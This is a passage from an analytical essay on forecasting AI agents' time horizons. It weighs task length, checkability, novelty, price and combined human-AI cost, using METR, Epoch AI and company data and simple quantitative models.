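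The trend has also been hard to extrapolate, even over ten months. Early in 2026 a METR employee wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that agents had outperformed their measured horizons on very long tasks, and guessed that horizons on software tasks like METR's would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. The November figure is about a quarter of that, but it comes from a new and harder set of tasks, so it doesn't strictly test the guess.

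Models did worse at work that needs judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI and had its staff score the results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also fell short of humans at scoring philosophical arguments. The material may be the same dataset of rated conceptual arguments that METR (2026) had used in September to test Claude Opus 5.5.

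These results fit the rubric above, in which evaluation design scored 2 for checkability and patching a known flaw scored 4, but they are weak evidence that checkability caused the difference. Designing an evaluation needs new ideas as well as judgement, and "useful to METR" is a demanding standard. It would help to know how often METR's staff would find experienced human researchers' designs useful under the same conditions. If the reference scores for the arguments come from human raters, a model also loses points whenever it disagrees with them, even when it is right.

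Models are improving at designing evaluations too. METR rated recent ones, such as Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier models were "clearly below the bar". No design was considered useful, so the bar must be lower than usefulness. Nobody can calculate a doubling time from two labels, or tell from them whether models' evaluation design is catching up with their coding or falling further behind. Newsroom America reports that Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

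A comparison within a single project avoids some of these problems, because the agents and the subject stay the same. In the July 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, described earlier, agents did all of the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the original authors rejected both results. The agents succeeded at the engineering, which a computer can check by running the code, and failed at the part that needed an expert's judgment. But the study covered only two questions, and the part the agents failed at also needed more new ideas.

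Results from earlier sections help to separate checkability from novelty.

| | Few new ideas needed | New ideas needed |
|---|---|---|
| A program gives a clear score | Fixing a bug that tests cover: often succeeds | Weak-to-strong training: beat the human baseline. Inventing a training method to match SDPO: failed |
| Someone has to judge | Translating a report: usually good | Answering an open research question: rejected twice |

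Neither condition in Greenblatt's hypothesis is strictly necessary. Models translate well even though checking a translation takes almost as much work as producing one, probably because they have learned from so many human examples. On the weak-to-strong problem, agents produced new methods that beat those of human researchers. A clear score isn't enough for success, since Epoch's two models had one and failed to match SDPO. Greater ability is unlikely to explain the weak-to-strong agents' success, because they ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which is older than both of Epoch's models. They may have had an easier target, and they worked with small models, which take few resources to experiment on. If that explains their success, the resources each check requires matter as well as its clarity.

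### Horizons in other kinds of work

METR found similar exponential trends in time horizons across several domains, but the horizons themselves differed greatly in length. It expects them to span several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. In its mid-2025 comparison, horizons for operating a computer through its screen were roughly 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, mathematics and science questions. The models of the time were poor at reading screens and clicking in the right place. A checkability score would not have predicted that weakness, because most of the screen tasks also had automatic checks.

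Rates of progress may also differ between tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all focused on programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers and developers have concentrated their training. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up on work that is harder to verify. A fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, even though it also consists of programming problems that a program scores. Models have no external tools in that test, and developers have not focused their recent training on this way of working. Epoch AI adds that the data from before reasoning models cover only about a year, so an acceleration could easily have gone undetected. If the difference is real, being easy to check makes a skill trainable, but progress speeds up only when developers choose to train it.

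Companies' own records suggest a large gap between benchmarks and everyday work. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on the more verifiable tasks in METR's original set. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons inferred from models' scores on a general index of capabilities. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the internal horizons as about 16 minutes for OpenAI (after an adjustment) and nine for Google, so the inferred ones would be roughly nine hours and six hours.

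That 33-fold gap is not a reliable estimate of the effect of checkability. The horizons are inferred rather than measured, and an employee's request may depend on earlier conversations, be badly worded or be something nobody expected an agent to manage. METR's experiment with the maintainers is a cleaner comparison because it changed only the standard of success. Replacing automatic tests with the maintainers' verdicts cut one model's horizon by a factor of about six. The maintainers also cared about code quality, so that drop reflects a higher standard as well as a less checkable one.

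Within checkable software work, the time a task takes a human is still the best-tested predictor, and there is no good evidence that checkability adds much to it. Across different kinds of work, models do tend to be weaker where checking is harder. That pattern is useful for a rough forecast, but it may result as much from novelty, missing context and developers' choice of training tasks as from checkability. Hardly any of this evidence concerns breadth or required autonomy. Ge and colleagues' features include specialised knowledge, which is closer to depth than to the number of fields a task involves, and nearly every agent in these tests worked alone.

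### Price, several attributes and combined cost

Price looked like a promising alternative to human time because clients have already put a price on millions of jobs. But the prices in SWE-Lancer, the benchmark of freelance programming work, tracked difficulty poorly. One likely reason is that a price reflects what a job is worth to the client as well as the work it takes. A shop might pay $1,000 for a 20-minute repair to its payment page, and $250 for two days of tidying up old code. Even if every client paid strictly by the hour, rates would differ between programmers. On a logarithmic scale,

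$$\log(\text{price}) = \log(\text{hours}) + \log(\text{hourly rate})$$

so if rates varied as widely as hours and independently of them, price and hours would have a correlation of only 0.71. Hours are an imperfect guide to difficulty for AI in the first place, and price adds more noise.

Forecasters could instead track several attributes at once. One simple model gives the odds of success as

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \theta - a\log t - b\,(4 - C)$$

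where $C$ is the task's checkability on the rubric from 0 to 5, and $a$ and $b$ measure how much length and poor checkability reduce success. With invented values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.7$, each step down in checkability halves the horizon. A model with a 27-hour horizon on tasks that score 4 would then have one of about three and a half hours on tasks that score 1. Forecasters could also watch whether $b$ shrinks over time, which would mean that progress on checkable tasks was spreading to the rest. The model treats every step on the rubric as equally large, which may be wrong, and a further term for breadth or novelty would need more data. If researchers sorted METR's 228 tasks into three levels each of length, checkability and breadth, the 27 groups would have about eight tasks each, and in practice the hard-to-check groups would be empty.

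Another option is to use the scores to predict combined cost instead of pass rate. A pass rate counts a nearly finished answer as a failure, even though a person may be able to repair it quickly. Combined cost is the total cost of getting a task done to the required standard with people and AI together, including the time people spend on instructions, checks and repairs.

METR's early study of 18 software changes shows how much the choice matters. The agent passed the tests 38% of the time, and repairing a change that had passed took an estimated 26 minutes, compared with 78 to make one without AI. If people redo every failed change from the beginning, the average falls to

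$$0.38 \times 26 + 0.62 \times 78 \approx 58 \text{ minutes}$$

The same agent had a success rate of 38% by the tests and 0% by the reviewers' standard, yet it saved about a quarter of people's time, not counting the cost of running it. Combined cost is also easier to apply to fuzzy tasks, because a reviewer can keep working on a report until it is good enough instead of passing or failing it. Reviewers may still disagree about when a report is good enough.

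Combined cost can't replace the attributes as a predictor, because nobody can measure it until an AI has attempted the task, and it changes with wages, the price of computing and the user's skill. It is more useful as the outcome to predict from scores for length, checkability and breadth. For Tool AI it may be a better outcome than unaided success, because the proposal assumes that people stay involved.
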